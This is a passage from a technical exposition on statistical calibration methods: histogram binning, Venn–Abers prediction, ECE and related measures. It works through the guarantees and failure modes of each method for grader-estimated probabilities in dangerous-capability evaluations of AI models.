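| 10 | 5% | 0–17% | 2–10% |
| 20 | 10% | 0–24% | 6–16% |
| 50 | 25% | 8–42% | 18–33% |
| 120 | 60% | 42–78% | 52–68% |

Like the theorem, the exact ranges hold for any distribution of scores and outcomes. Independent answers from one bin all have the same chance π_b of being useful, so the number of useful answers among them is always binomial. Every stated probability in the table is within about 8.5 points of both ends of its exact range, compared with 18 points for Theorem 4.

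Exact limits also show that the top fixed-width bin establishes little. With 16 useful answers out of 20, the exact range is 52% to 96%. Theorem 4 gives a margin greater than 1, so it excludes no possible rate.

### Using the same labels twice

Theorem 4 takes the bins as given, but an evaluator has to look at scores to make equal-count bins. Gupta and colleagues therefore split the calibration set at random. One part sets the bin edges, and the other supplies the observed rates. Their Theorem 5 shows that if the first part is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − α every bin contains at least

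n₂/(2B) − √(n₂ ln(2B/α) / 2)

of the n₂ answers in the second part. If the evaluator divides the 1,000 answers in half, this comes to 50 − 34 = 16 answers per bin, although the expected number is about 100. With 16 labels, even a bin without a single useful answer has a Theorem 4 margin of 0.94.

In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) calculate that histogram binning with sample splitting needs about 17,500 labels to guarantee a margin of 0.1 with α = 0.1 and ten bins. They then prove that splitting is unnecessary.

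Their argument is easiest to follow with two bins. If 999 labelled answers are ranked by score, the edge between the bins is the median score, which belongs to the 500th answer. Although the edge and the answers around it depend on each other, once the median is known, the 499 answers below it have the same distribution as 499 fresh, independent draws from all answers that score below that value. Their labels are therefore independent, and each is "yes" with probability equal to the lower bin's true rate. The same holds above the median. The median answer is the only exception, and the method leaves it out when computing the rates. With five bins and 1,000 answers, it leaves out four answers, one at each edge.

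The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every stated probability is within

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency at that value, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. For 1,000 answers, five bins and α = 0.1, this is √(4.61/398) = 0.108. The original form of histogram binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed in 2001, keeps the answers at the edges. That adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the margin, or half a percentage point here.

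This margin is the same for every bin because it ignores the observed rate. It is narrower than Theorem 4's margin for the top bin (0.108 instead of 0.18) but wider for the bottom bin (0.108 instead of 0.075). An evaluator can use exact binomial limits instead of either margin. These limits require only that the labels in each bin be independent with a common rate, which is true given the edges. They therefore work for equal-count bins without splitting, with 199 labels in most bins instead of 200.

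The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, so it suits continuous scores. For graders that give the same score more than once, Gupta and Ramdas remove the assumption by adding a randomisation step.

They also distinguish two guarantees. The margin of 0.108 holds for all stated values at once, which they call conditional calibration. Approximate calibration, as defined earlier, is what they call marginal, because it only limits the chance that a new answer gets a probability that is off by more than the margin. In their example, a predictor states 20% for nine items in ten, where the true frequency is 30%, and 80% for the rest, where the true frequency is 60%. With α = 0.1, it satisfies the marginal definition with a margin of 0.1, yet it is wrong by 20 points on the items with the highest stated probability. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care most about those items, so they should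 prefer the conditional guarantee.

Marginal calibration needs fewer labels than conditional calibration because its margin depends on ln(2/α) instead of ln(2B/α). For the 1,000 answers, this lowers the margin from 0.108 to 0.087. For ten bins and a margin of 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas report that marginal calibration needs 1,500 labels and conditional calibration needs 2,900. The proof requires every bin to have a different probability, because bins with the same value count as one group, so the method adds tiny random amounts to break ties. Gupta and Ramdas also show that the expected ECE is at most √(B/(2n)), apart from the tiny random amounts. This bound is 0.05 for the example, and it holds even in the striped world.

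### Labelling until the margin is small enough

Expert panels are expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to label a batch, look at the result and then decide whether to continue. The margins so far were derived under the assumption that the number of labels does not depend on the results. An evaluator who checks after every batch and chooses when to stop has many chances to stop on a misleading result.

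Theorem 6 of Gupta and colleagues gives a margin that is valid at every sample size simultaneously, for bins chosen in advance:

|π_b − π̂_b| ≤ [7 √(V⁺ ln(1 + ln V⁺)) + 5.3 ln(6.3B/α)] / N_b.

Here V⁺ is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome in the bin and the average of the outcomes before it. For 200 answers with a 10% rate, V⁺ is about 18, which gives a margin of ±0.33, compared with ±0.14 when the sample size is fixed. At 2,000 answers the margins are ±0.08 and ±0.03. The ratio between the two margins grows very slowly with sample size, as an iterated logarithm, but the constants are large.

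An evaluator who can fix a limited number of looks in advance should do that instead. With ten planned looks, each can use a tenth of α in Theorem 4. The margin for 200 answers is then ±0.19 at each look, and all ten margins hold simultaneously.

### How many bins

More bins allow more distinct probabilities but leave fewer labels in each bin. For 1,000 answers and α = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas's conditional margin grows quickly as the number of bins increases.

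| Bins | Labels per bin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | ±0.06 |
| 5 | 200 | ±0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | ±0.16 |
| 20 | 50 | ±0.25 |
| 50 | 20 | ±0.43 |

A single bin would have the smallest margin, but every answer would get the same probability, 20%. If the observed rates in the five-bin example are the true ones, the average squared difference between probability and outcome is 0.113 with five bins and 0.16 with one. Merging only the top two bins would give 400 answers a probability of 42.5% instead of 25% or 60%, leaving no answers for a decision-maker who wants to act on anything above 50%.

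Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 labels, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and describe the balance between finer and more reliable probabilities as subjective. No theorem determines the right balance, because it depends on which is more useful to the user.

### A floor for rare events

The grader itself may also produce discrete outputs, for example by returning only multiples of 0.05. When the outcome is rare, such a grid can make calibration impossible. Rafe and Das derive the condition under which this happens and call it a resolution floor.

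Let δ be the smallest positive value on the grid, q the share of items that receive exactly zero, and ρ the base rate, meaning the share of all items that have the outcome. Every item outside the share q receives at least δ, so the average stated probability is at least δ(1 − q). For a calibrated predictor the average stated probability equals ρ. Therefore ρ ≥ δ(1 − q), or

q ≥ 1 − ρ/δ.

With steps of 0.05 and a base rate of 0.002, q has to be at least 1 − 0.002/0.05 = 0.96. Out of 100,000 answers, 200 would be useful. A calibrated grader would have to give exactly zero to at least 96,000 answers, none of them useful, which few graders can do. All 200 useful answers would then be among the remaining 4,000 or fewer.

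If the grader returns zero less often than this, its ECE is at least δ(1 − q) − ρ, because the average gap between scores and outcome rates cannot be smaller than the difference between their averages. A grader that never returns zero has an ECE of at least 0.048 here. Better ranking does not lower this bound, which depends only on δ, q and ρ.

For a rare event, the ratio between the stated and true probabilities usually matters more than the absolute difference, and 0.05 is 25 times 0.002. Someone who added up the stated probabilities over a million requests would expect at least 50,000 useful answers when the true number was 2,000.

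Rafe and Das found a real case in Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each of a set of fixed questions. In 2.4 million answers about crash reports, its probabilities ran from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. Four of the nine factors they could compare with police codes had base rates below 0.01, so the floor on calibration error applied. For phone use, the floor was 0.0057, a little over a quarter of the measured error of 0.020, and the rest of the error had other causes.

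The floor also depends on how the base rate is measured. Police codes often omit details in the officer's written account, and human readers found phone use in about 0.8% of reports, almost twice the rate in the codes. With that base rate, the floor is only about 0.002. The effect was more obvious for mentions of pregnancy, which human labelers found in roughly 0.2% of reports. The average stated probability was 1.2%, and 80% of that average came from reports at the minimum value of 0.01.

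Histogram binning can fix this because it replaces the grader's values with observed rates, which don't have to be on the grader's grid. But with 200 labels in a bin, the smallest positive rate it can produce is 0.005. If the true rate is 0.002, there is a 67% chance that the bin contains no useful answers and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 0.005. These errors cancel out over many calibration sets, unlike the grader's constant overstatement, but the evaluator has only one set. When the bin has no useful answers, the exact upper limit on the rate is 0.019, almost ten times the true rate. Lowering that limit to 0.002 would require about 1,950 labelled answers in the bin, none of them useful.

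### When real requests differ from the test

The results so far assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but in deployment the mix of requests will be different. Gupta and colleagues treat one form of this problem, covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but E[Y | X], the probability of the outcome for a given item, stays the same. A constant E[Y | X] is plausible when X is the full text and Y is the panel's verdict, because a panel should judge a text the same way wherever it came from.

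The remedy is to weight the labelled answers. Let w(x) be the ratio between how common item x is in the real population and how common it is in the test. The rate for a bin becomes

Σ w(Xᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ),

where both sums run over the labelled answers in that bin. Recall the 100 answers at 0.30, half on one topic with 27 useful and half on another with 3 useful. If real requests in this group are 90% about the first topic, its answers get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted rate is (1.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 3) / 100 = 49%. An evaluator who ignored the shift would report 30%.

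Theorem 7 gives a guarantee for equal-count bins if the weights are known exactly and lie between two positive bounds L and U. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

c (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / (2n)),

provided that n is also at least c (U/L)² B ln²(6B/α). Here c is a constant that does not depend on the distribution, and the theorem leaves its value open. For the 1,000 answers the square root is 0.12. If the weights span a ratio of ten, for example from 0.5 to 5, the factor (U/L)² is 100. Even with c = 1, the bound is then 12, which is meaningless for a probability. Because the error falls with the square root of n, offsetting a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many labels, or ten million.

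The actual loss can be far smaller. A common rule estimates the number of equally weighted observations that would carry the same information as (Σw)²/Σw². In the two-topic example it gives 61 out of 100, although the weights span a ratio of nine. Rafe and Das weighted their human labels to match the full population of crash reports. Their weights spanned a factor of 189, and they estimate that their 2,416 judgments carried as much information as about 1,265 equally weighted ones. The loss is large when a few items carry a large share of the total weight, and the ratio U/L does not measure how often the extreme weights occur.

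Gupta and colleagues also tried weighting in a small simulation with three features and a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). They estimated the weights from 2,000 unlabelled items from each population. On the target population, the raw classifier had an ECE of 0.023. Ordinary binning, with rates from the source population, raised it to 0.047, while weighted binning reduced it to 0.017. The true weights come arbitrarily close to zero, so U/L is infinite and Theorem 7 gives no guarantee, but weighting still reduced the ECE. This is a single artificial example, which the researchers call a proof of concept.

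The finite-sample guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated. Gupta and colleagues show only that the calibration error still goes to zero if the estimated weights converge to the true ones, and that convergence depends on assumptions about the two populations.

Suppose the evaluator can't estimate the weights but is willing to assume that they span a ratio of at most R. The worst case puts the highest weight on every useful answer and the lowest on every other. An observed rate r could then correspond to a real rate as high as

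rR / (rR + 1 − r),

and the opposite assignment gives a minimum of r / (r + (1 − r)R). For r = 10% and R = 10, the real rate could be anywhere from 1% to 53%, before any allowance for sampling error.

A developer can at least sample ordinary users' logged requests and compare them with the test questions, but has no comparable sample of attackers' requests. Before release there are none, and a red team (people the developer pays to attack the model) may not resemble the attackers who turn up later. After release, the logs mix attackers' requests with everyone else's. Classifying them is uncertain and misses the attackers who are best at hiding. Attackers also rephrase a request until something works, so the population of requests depends on the model and its safeguards and shifts whenever the developer changes either. Some of their requests may be of a kind the test did not include. For those,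 w is infinite, and no weighting of the labelled answers can make up for the missing labels.

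## Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction

Isotonic regression uses the labelled answers to set both the number of bins and their edges, whereas histogram binning leaves the number of bins to the evaluator. It fits the step function that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability without ever decreasing as the score rises, and each step is a bin.

### Pooling eight answers by hand

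Suppose the panel has read only eight answers and found those with scores 0.15, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 useful. The fitting procedure, pool-adjacent-violators, starts with each answer in its own group, so each group's rate of useful answers is either 0% or 100%. Whenever a group has a higher rate than the next group up the scale, the procedure merges the two.

The rate falls from 100% at 0.15 to 0% at 0.25, so the procedure merges these two answers into a group with a rate of 50%. That is still higher than the 0% at 0.35, so that answer joins the group and the rate drops to 33%. Further up, the answers at 0.60 and 0.75 merge at 50%. This is lower than the 100% at 0.50, so that answer joins them and the group's rate becomes 67%. The procedure then stops because the rates rise from group to group.

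| Score | Outcome | Group | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | A | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1 | B | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0 | B | 33% |
| 0.35 | 0 | B | 33% |
| 0.50 | 1 | C | 67% |
| 0.60 | 1 | C | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0 | C | 67% |
| 0.90 | 1 | D | 100% |

Every fitted probability is the share of useful answers in its group, so the fit is perfectly calibrated on the eight labelled answers, but it may not be on new ones. It gives 0% to any answer that scores below 0.05 and 100% to any that scores above 0.90, each because of a single label. More labels make the middle groups larger, but the groups at the ends can stay small. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, point out that a single useful answer among those given 0% makes the log loss, a standard measure of forecast quality, infinite.

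The margins for histogram binning don't apply to isotonic regression, because Gupta and Ramdas's proof needs bin edges that depend only on the scores, and isotonic regression also uses the labels to place its edges. A weaker measure, the cutoff calibration error, does have a distribution-free bound. For the ordinary calibration error, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) prove in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* that, in large samples, the average squared error shrinks like n^(−2/3), so the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3).

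One condition of the theorem limits the total amount the true frequency can rise and fall along the score scale. In the striped world that total is about 330 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee with 1,000 labels. Isotonic regression would still do well there because it averages over the stripes, as binning does.

### Adding the new answer twice

Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, proposed a modification that fits isotonic regression twice for each new answer, once with the answer labeled 0 and once with it labeled 1. The method reports both fitted probabilities at the answer's score, p0 and p1.

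If the new answer scores 0.30, it joins group B whichever label it is given. With label 0, one of the group's four answers is useful, so p0 = 25%, and with label 1, two of the four are, so p1 = 50%. If the new answer scores 0.42, between groups B and C, the group it joins depends on its label. With label 0 it joins B, where one answer in four is then useful (p0 = 25%), and with label 1 it joins C, where three in four are (p1 = 75%).

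| Score of the new answer | p0 | p1 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 40% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.42 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 100% | 71% |

The last column combines the two probabilities with the usual formula,

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

Vovk and Petej derive the formula p = p1/(1 − p0 + p1) from the log loss, which is −ln p if the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. They choose p so that the extra loss compared with stating p1 when the answer is useful equals the extra loss compared with stating p0 when it isn't. At a score of 0.30, where p0 = 25% and p1 = 50%, the formula gives 40%. This adds ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 to the loss if the answer is useful and ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 if it isn't. The formula gives a probability closer to 50% than the midpoint of p0 and p1. For rare outcomes, the result is close to p1. For example, p0 = 0% and p1 = 1% give 0.99%,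 almost twice the midpoint.

The 2012 method also retrains the scoring model with each of the two labels. The version above, from Vovk and colleagues, trains it once and keeps a separate calibration set. If an evaluator does neither, the probabilities can be miscalibrated. Vovk and Petej show this with an artificial scoring function that memorises its training items and gives every new item a higher score than any of them. When the same items are used for calibration, the method gives probabilities of about 67% and 100% for new items whose true rate is 50%. Tuning the grader's prompt on the 1,000 labelled answers and then calibrating on them carries the same risk.

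### What the theorem guarantees

Write P_Y for the probability that matches the outcome, which is p1 if the new answer is useful and p0 if it isn't. Vovk and Petej prove that if the labelled answers and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, then

E[Y | P_Y] = P_Y.

One of the two Venn–Abers probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but the unknown outcome determines which one. This holds exactly for every distribution and sample size, including when scores are continuous.

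The eight answers show how the proof works. Suppose the new answer at 0.30 is not useful. Isotonic regression on all nine answers, with their true labels, gives a group of four from 0.15 to 0.35, one of them useful. Since all nine are independent draws from one distribution, each was equally likely to be the new one. If the new one was any of these four, P_Y is 25%, because adding its true label to the other eight gives the same nine labelled answers. One of the four is useful, so a new answer in this group is useful with probability 25%. The same reasoning applies to every other group.

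The proof works for any rule that groups the answers without regard to their order. This general method is called Venn prediction. With fixed bins, for example, if 120 of the 200 answers in a bin are useful, a new answer in that bin gets two probabilities, 120/201 and 121/201, or 59.7% and 60.2%. Vovk and Petej also show that, under mild conditions, any method that ignores the order of the labelled answers and has this guarantee must include both probabilities from some Venn predictor in its output.

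The guarantee does not require the two numbers to be informative. A method that reports 0% and 100% for every answer satisfies it, because P_Y then equals Y. Van der Laan and Alaa note that histogram binning with one labelled item per bin leads to this kind of uninformative result.

### Does the interval contain the true probability?

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), a comparison of five calibration methods, describes the interval from p0 to p1 as "guaranteed to contain the true probability under standard I.I.D. assumptions", meaning independent draws from one distribution. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and a grader that gives every answer the same score is a counterexample.

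If every answer gets the same score, isotonic regression puts them all in one group. If 200 of the 1,000 labelled answers are useful, p0 is 200/1001 and p1 is 201/1001, so the Venn–Abers interval runs from 19.98% to 20.08%. Suppose the "true probability" means E[Y | X], the probability for a particular answer, and is 5% for four fifths of answers and 80% for the rest. The interval then contains the overall rate of 20% but not the true probability for any answer.

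The claim also fails if the "true probability" is the frequency among answers with the same score, which is 20% here. The interval contains 20% only if the calibration set has exactly 200 useful answers, which happens about 3% of the time. With 225 useful answers, which is within the range of chance, the interval runs from 22.5% to 22.6%. For a group fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues give an interval that contains the true frequency at least 90% of the time. For these 1,000 answers, their interval is the observed rate ±3.9 points, while the Venn–Abers interval is 0.1 points wide.

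The theorem holds even though both numbers can be 2.5 points too high, because P_Y depends on the outcome. P_Y equals 225/1001 either when 225 labelled answers are useful and the new answer is not, or when 224 are useful and the new answer is too. The new answer is useful in exactly 225/1001 of these cases, although the true rate is 20%. The theorem averages over all the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn, and it doesn't limit the error for the one the evaluator has.

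Vovk and Petej show that the overall rate of useful answers lies between the average p0 and the average p1, where the averages are over both calibration sets and new answers. But the interval between p0 and p1 for one answer is not a confidence interval, and with continuous scores a distribution-free confidence interval would have to stay wide. In *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, Petej and Vovk (2026) call covering E[Y | X] a "very different" problem. Mistaking the interval for a confidence interval doesn't affect Manokhin and Grønhaug's calibration measurements, because they first merge the two probabilities into one.

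### Why the merged number loses the guarantee

For the grader with only one score, the merging formula reduces to (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of useful answers among n labelled ones. With 225 useful answers out of 1,000, it gives 22.6%. The evaluator computes this number without the new answer's outcome, so among new answers that receive 22.6%, the share of useful ones is the true rate, 20%.

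A single probability merged from p0 and p1 would be exactly calibrated only if it equalled the true rate in every sample. No formula applied to a finite sample, including the midpoint, can do this for every possible rate. P_Y can be exactly calibrated only because it uses the outcome to choose between p0 and p1.

Petej and Vovk interpret the theorem to mean that the interval is approximately calibrated if it is narrow enough. The merged number is then certainly close to P_Y, but it can still be far from the true frequency. In this example it is off by 2.6 points, 26 times the width of the interval.

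Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that merging gives up perfect calibration, but they justify it by the accuracy of the merged probabilities in experiments. They also propose a cross-validated version, which splits the data into several parts, uses each in turn as the calibration set and merges all the results. Their evidence that this version is calibrated is also only experimental.

### Marks and subgroups

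Isotonic regression is calibrated on the data used to fit it. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* that if any procedure with this property is refitted with each possible outcome for a new item, the resulting set of forecasts contains a calibrated one for that item. Their outcomes are numbers, such as temperatures or days in intensive care, and each forecast is a probability distribution. If the experts gave marks from 0 to 100 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, an evaluator could use this approach to get a band of distributions for each new answer.

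Allen and colleagues compare a version that uses bins with one that uses isotonic regression. The isotonic version satisfies a slightly weaker definition of calibration, but its band is thicker where similar cases are rare, while the binned version's band has the same thickness throughout each bin.

An evaluator who needs only the expected mark can use Venn–Abers prediction directly, adding the new answer to the labelled answers once with a mark of 0 and once with 100. Petej and Vovk extend this to outcomes without fixed limits, such as hours of work saved, by replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. The guarantee then applies to the adjusted outcome, which equals the real one at least 99.8% of the time with 1,000 labelled answers and the mildest version of this adjustment.

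Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method to other kinds of prediction, such as quantiles, and to subgroups. In the earlier example, the hundred answers at 0.30 were useful 54% of the time on one topic and 6% on another. Their "Venn multicalibration" fits a correction that can vary by topic, again once for each possible outcome of the new answer. The resulting set of predictions contains one that is right on average within each topic, though not necessarily at each stated value.

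The experiment covered six datasets, with outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On three of them the sets were wide, with average widths from 0.14 to 0.67, and an ordinary one-number correction made the calibration error worse each time. On the dataset with the widest sets, which had 797 calibration items and 101 features, the error rose from 0.0099 to 0.0209. On the other three datasets the widths were about 0.01, and the correction reduced the error on two but raised it on the third, from 0.0073 to 0.0100. In this small sample, wide sets reliably indicated that the correction would do harm, but narrow sets did not rule it out. These corrections used linear regression, so the widths can't be used to set a threshold for Venn–Abers prediction.

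### When the gap is a useful warning

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), an earlier paper by van der Laan and Alaa, describes how the gap between the two probabilities widens when isotonic regression overfits a small sample. Whether a gap is too wide depends on the number of labels behind the estimate. If a new answer falls into a group of N labelled answers and its label doesn't change which other answers are in the group, the gap is exactly 1/(N + 1). The standard error of the group's rate shrinks only as 1/√N, so it is usually much larger than the gap.

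| Gap between p0 and p1 | Labelled answers in the group | Standard error of a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 | 3 points |
| 0.01 | 99 | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 19 | 11 points |
| 0.10 | 9 | 15 points |
| 0.25 | 3 | 26 points |

These standard errors are rough, and probably too small, because isotonic regression uses the labels to choose its groups. A gap of 0.05 is still a clear warning, because it means that only about twenty labels support the estimate, and an error of 20 points would not be surprising. An estimate near 30% needs a gap of about 0.01 or less to be accurate to within about ten points. A gap of any size matters if a decision threshold falls inside it. For example, an evaluator who sends every answer above 50% for expert review can't tell from these eight labels whether to send the answer at 0.42, because its two probabilities are 25% and 75%.

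The gap between p0 and p1 is a poor guide to uncertainty when outcomes are rare. If a new answer scores lower than 200 labelled answers, none of them useful, p0 is 0% and p1 is at most 1/201, or 0.5%. The exact upper limit for no useful answers out of 200 was 1.9%, so an evaluator who treats p1 as the worst case could understate the risk almost fourfold. The gap also can't be used to detect a change in the population, because it depends only on the labelled answers and the new score. It can be just as narrow when attackers' requests are nothing like the test questions.

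## Weaker guarantees that continuous scores can have

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a finished predictor with continuous output, such as a Platt-scaled grader, and 1,000 labelled answers. The evaluator only wants to check that the predictor's ECE is low, but this too is impossible without assumptions. The evaluator can instead check a weaker property than low ECE, or assume something about how the true frequency changes with the score.

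### Certifying a low ECE

A certificate here means an upper limit on the ECE, calculated from n labelled answers, that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution. In Theorem 12.5, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the scores are continuous, then with probability at least 1 − δ this limit is no lower than

E|Y − f(X)|,

the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome itself. Outcomes are 0 or 1, so this distance is large even for excellent forecasts. A calibrated 30% is 0.7 away from the outcome three times in ten and 0.3 away otherwise, which averages 0.42. For a perfectly calibrated predictor whose values are spread evenly over the scale, the average is 1/3. A valid procedure will therefore almost always report a limit of at least 1/3 for a predictor whose ECE is 0, however many labels it uses.

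Like the earlier proofs, this one uses a long, fixed list of labelled answers. On that list the ECE is the average distance between the label and the stated probability, so a valid upper limit must be at least that high. The limit must be just as high for the original distribution, because no one can tell from the labels whether they came from the list or from that distribution.

An evaluator can compute this crude limit, since the ECE never exceeds E|Y − f(X)|, the expected distance between the outcome and the stated probability. The limit is the average distance over the 1,000 answers, plus 0.04 for sampling error at 95% confidence. The average can look reassuring when the predicted outcome is rare. If 1% of answers are useful and the predictor states about 1% for every answer, the average is only 0.02, but an error of two percentage points would be twice the stated probability.

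Assuming that the true frequency is a continuous function of the score does not help, because a steep ramp can replace each jump. The evaluator does not know how narrow the stripes might be, so no fixed number of labels is enough for every continuous curve. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Donghwan Lee and colleagues that some continuous curves make the ECE impossible to estimate. The 2025 paper describes the error as persisting even with infinite data, which is too strong for any single curve. For example, several billion labels would reveal the stripes in the striped world.

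### Why the usual estimate comes out too low

Most published ECE figures are binned. The evaluator groups answers by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of answers. Errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin covering 20% to 40% have a stated probability of 25% and a true frequency of 35%, and the other half have a stated probability of 35% and a true frequency of 25%. Both averages are 30%, so the bin shows no gap, although every stated probability in it is wrong by ten points.

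Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the binned ECE is never larger than the ECE, and give an example where the difference is about as large as possible. Items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome occurs only for those in the middle half. The predicted probability rises steadily from 49.5% at 0 to 50.5% at 1. Each prediction belongs to a single item whose outcome is certain, so the ECE is 0.5. With two bins split at 50%, the binned ECE is 0.0025.

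Sampling error also pushes the estimate upward. Observed rates differ from true ones by chance, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with evenly spread values and 1,000 labels, the estimate averages about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. More bins reduce the cancellation within bins but add noise. An evaluator can't infer the size of one error from the other. In the striped world, where reporting the score gives an ECE of 1/3, an evaluator with ten bins would also see about 0.03.

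Binned estimates can still show that a predictor is miscalibrated. With ten bins fixed in advance and 1,000 labels, Theorem 12.4 of Angelopoulos and colleagues implies, at 95% confidence, that the binned ECE is at least the estimate minus 0.18. The ECE is at least as large as the binned ECE, so this lower limit applies to both, and an estimate of 0.25 would show that the predictor is miscalibrated. The theorem also gives an upper limit of the estimate plus 0.08, but only for the binned ECE, so even an estimate of 0 would not show that the ECE is low.

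### Distance from calibration

Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a miscalibration measure: a low value means the forecasts are safe to act on, evaluators can estimate it efficiently from samples, small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly, and it extends beyond yes-or-no outcomes. They find that ECE has only the first property and that no known measure has all four.

The distance from calibration (dCE) is designed to have the third. It is

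dCE(f) = inf E|g(X) − f(X)|,

where the infimum is over all perfectly calibrated predictors g. In the earlier example, where changes from the ninth decimal place onward raised the ECE from 0 to 0.14, the dCE stays below one in a hundred million, because the original forecasts are a perfectly calibrated predictor very close by. It is never larger than the ECE, since one candidate for g is the true frequency at each stated value.

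An upper limit on the dCE is also available without assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the scale into K equal intervals. For each one they compare the number of useful answers with the number expected if every answer in it had the probability at the interval's upper end. The estimate is the sum of the absolute differences divided by n. Adding 1/K for the rounding and √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) for chance gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the limit averages at most

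2/K + √(K/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

At 95% confidence, this is 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 25 intervals, and 0.06 with 100,000 labels and 117 intervals. It goes to zero as the number of labels grows, which no valid limit on the ECE of a continuous predictor does.

A small dCE can still cause problems for people who use the forecasts. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which 75% of items have the outcome. Stating 75% for every item is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the predictor instead states 74.9% for every item that has the outcome and 75.1% for every item that does not. Each forecast moves by only 0.1 percentage points, so the dCE is at most 0.001, but the ECE is 0.376.

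Suppose the items are answers, the outcome is usefulness, and a developer blocks every answer with a stated probability of at least 75%. That threshold is right if blocking a useless answer costs 0.75 and releasing a useful one costs 0.25. The developer now blocks all the useless answers and releases all the useful ones, at an average cost of

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375.

Blocking everything would have cost 0.1875, so the developer would have done twice as well by ignoring the forecasts.

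The example depends on a sharp threshold in the middle of a cluster of forecasts. A small dCE does protect decisions that change gradually with the forecast. Suppose the developer sends each answer to expert review with a chance equal to its stated probability. The forecasts can then be used to predict the share of answers that will be both reviewed and useful. Rossellini and colleagues quote an inequality showing that the actual share differs from this prediction by at most twice the dCE. But safety policies tend to use thresholds, and a low dCE provides little assurance about those decisions.

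### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that suits thresholds. The cutoff calibration error is

Δ(f) = sup |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|,

where the supremum is over all intervals I of stated probabilities and the indicator 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 for items whose stated probability lies in I and 0 for the rest. For each interval, it compares the share of all items that are in the interval and useful with the share that the forecasts imply. The predictor that stated 10% for 800 answers (true frequency 5%) and 60% for 200 (true frequency 80%) had an ECE of 0.08. An interval around 10% gives an error of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, an interval around 60% gives 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, and in an interval that includes both values the two errors cancel. The cutoff error is therefore 0.04.

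To estimate it, an evaluator sorts the labelled answers by stated probability and keeps a running total, starting from zero, of outcome minus stated probability. The estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by the number of answers. In the hand-worked example of eight answers, treating the raw scores as probabilities gives a highest total of 1.10 and a lowest of −0.05, so the estimate is 1.15/8 ≈ 0.14. The difference comes from the interval from 0.15 to 0.60, where the scores add up to 1.85 expected useful answers but the panel found three.

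The three measures are related by

dCE²/9 ≤ Δ ≤ ECE.

All three measures are zero exactly when the predictor is perfectly calibrated, but a small value of a weaker measure does not imply a small value of a stronger one. In the striped world, the cutoff error is close to zero because any interval that contains a noticeable share of answers averages over millions of stripes. In the 75% example, the cutoff error is 0.19, so it detects the problem that the dCE misses. The square makes the left-hand inequality weak, so a cutoff error of 0.01 implies only that the dCE is at most 0.3.

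Rossellini and colleagues prove that a low cutoff error limits how much someone who acts above a threshold could gain by choosing a different one. Suppose a false alarm has loss τ and a miss has loss 1 − τ, so that acting at a probability of τ or more would be best if the forecasts were calibrated. Then switching to any other threshold on the same forecasts, including "always act" and "never act", lowers the average loss by at most 2Δ. A low ECE gives a stronger guarantee, because no rule based on the forecasts can improve on the threshold by more than the ECE. However, some of the additional rules this covers are absurd. In the 75% example, the best rule is to block answers at 74.9% and release those at 75.1%, which nobody would do without knowing how the predictor was wrong.

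The protection this gives depends on the size of the losses. Suppose 20% of answers are useful and the developer reviews every answer at 10% or above, with a loss of 0.1 for a needless review and 0.9 for a miss. Reviewing every answer gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and reviewing none gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. With a cutoff error of 0.05, the guarantee permits an average loss 0.10 above that of the best threshold, which can be as bad as reviewing nothing.

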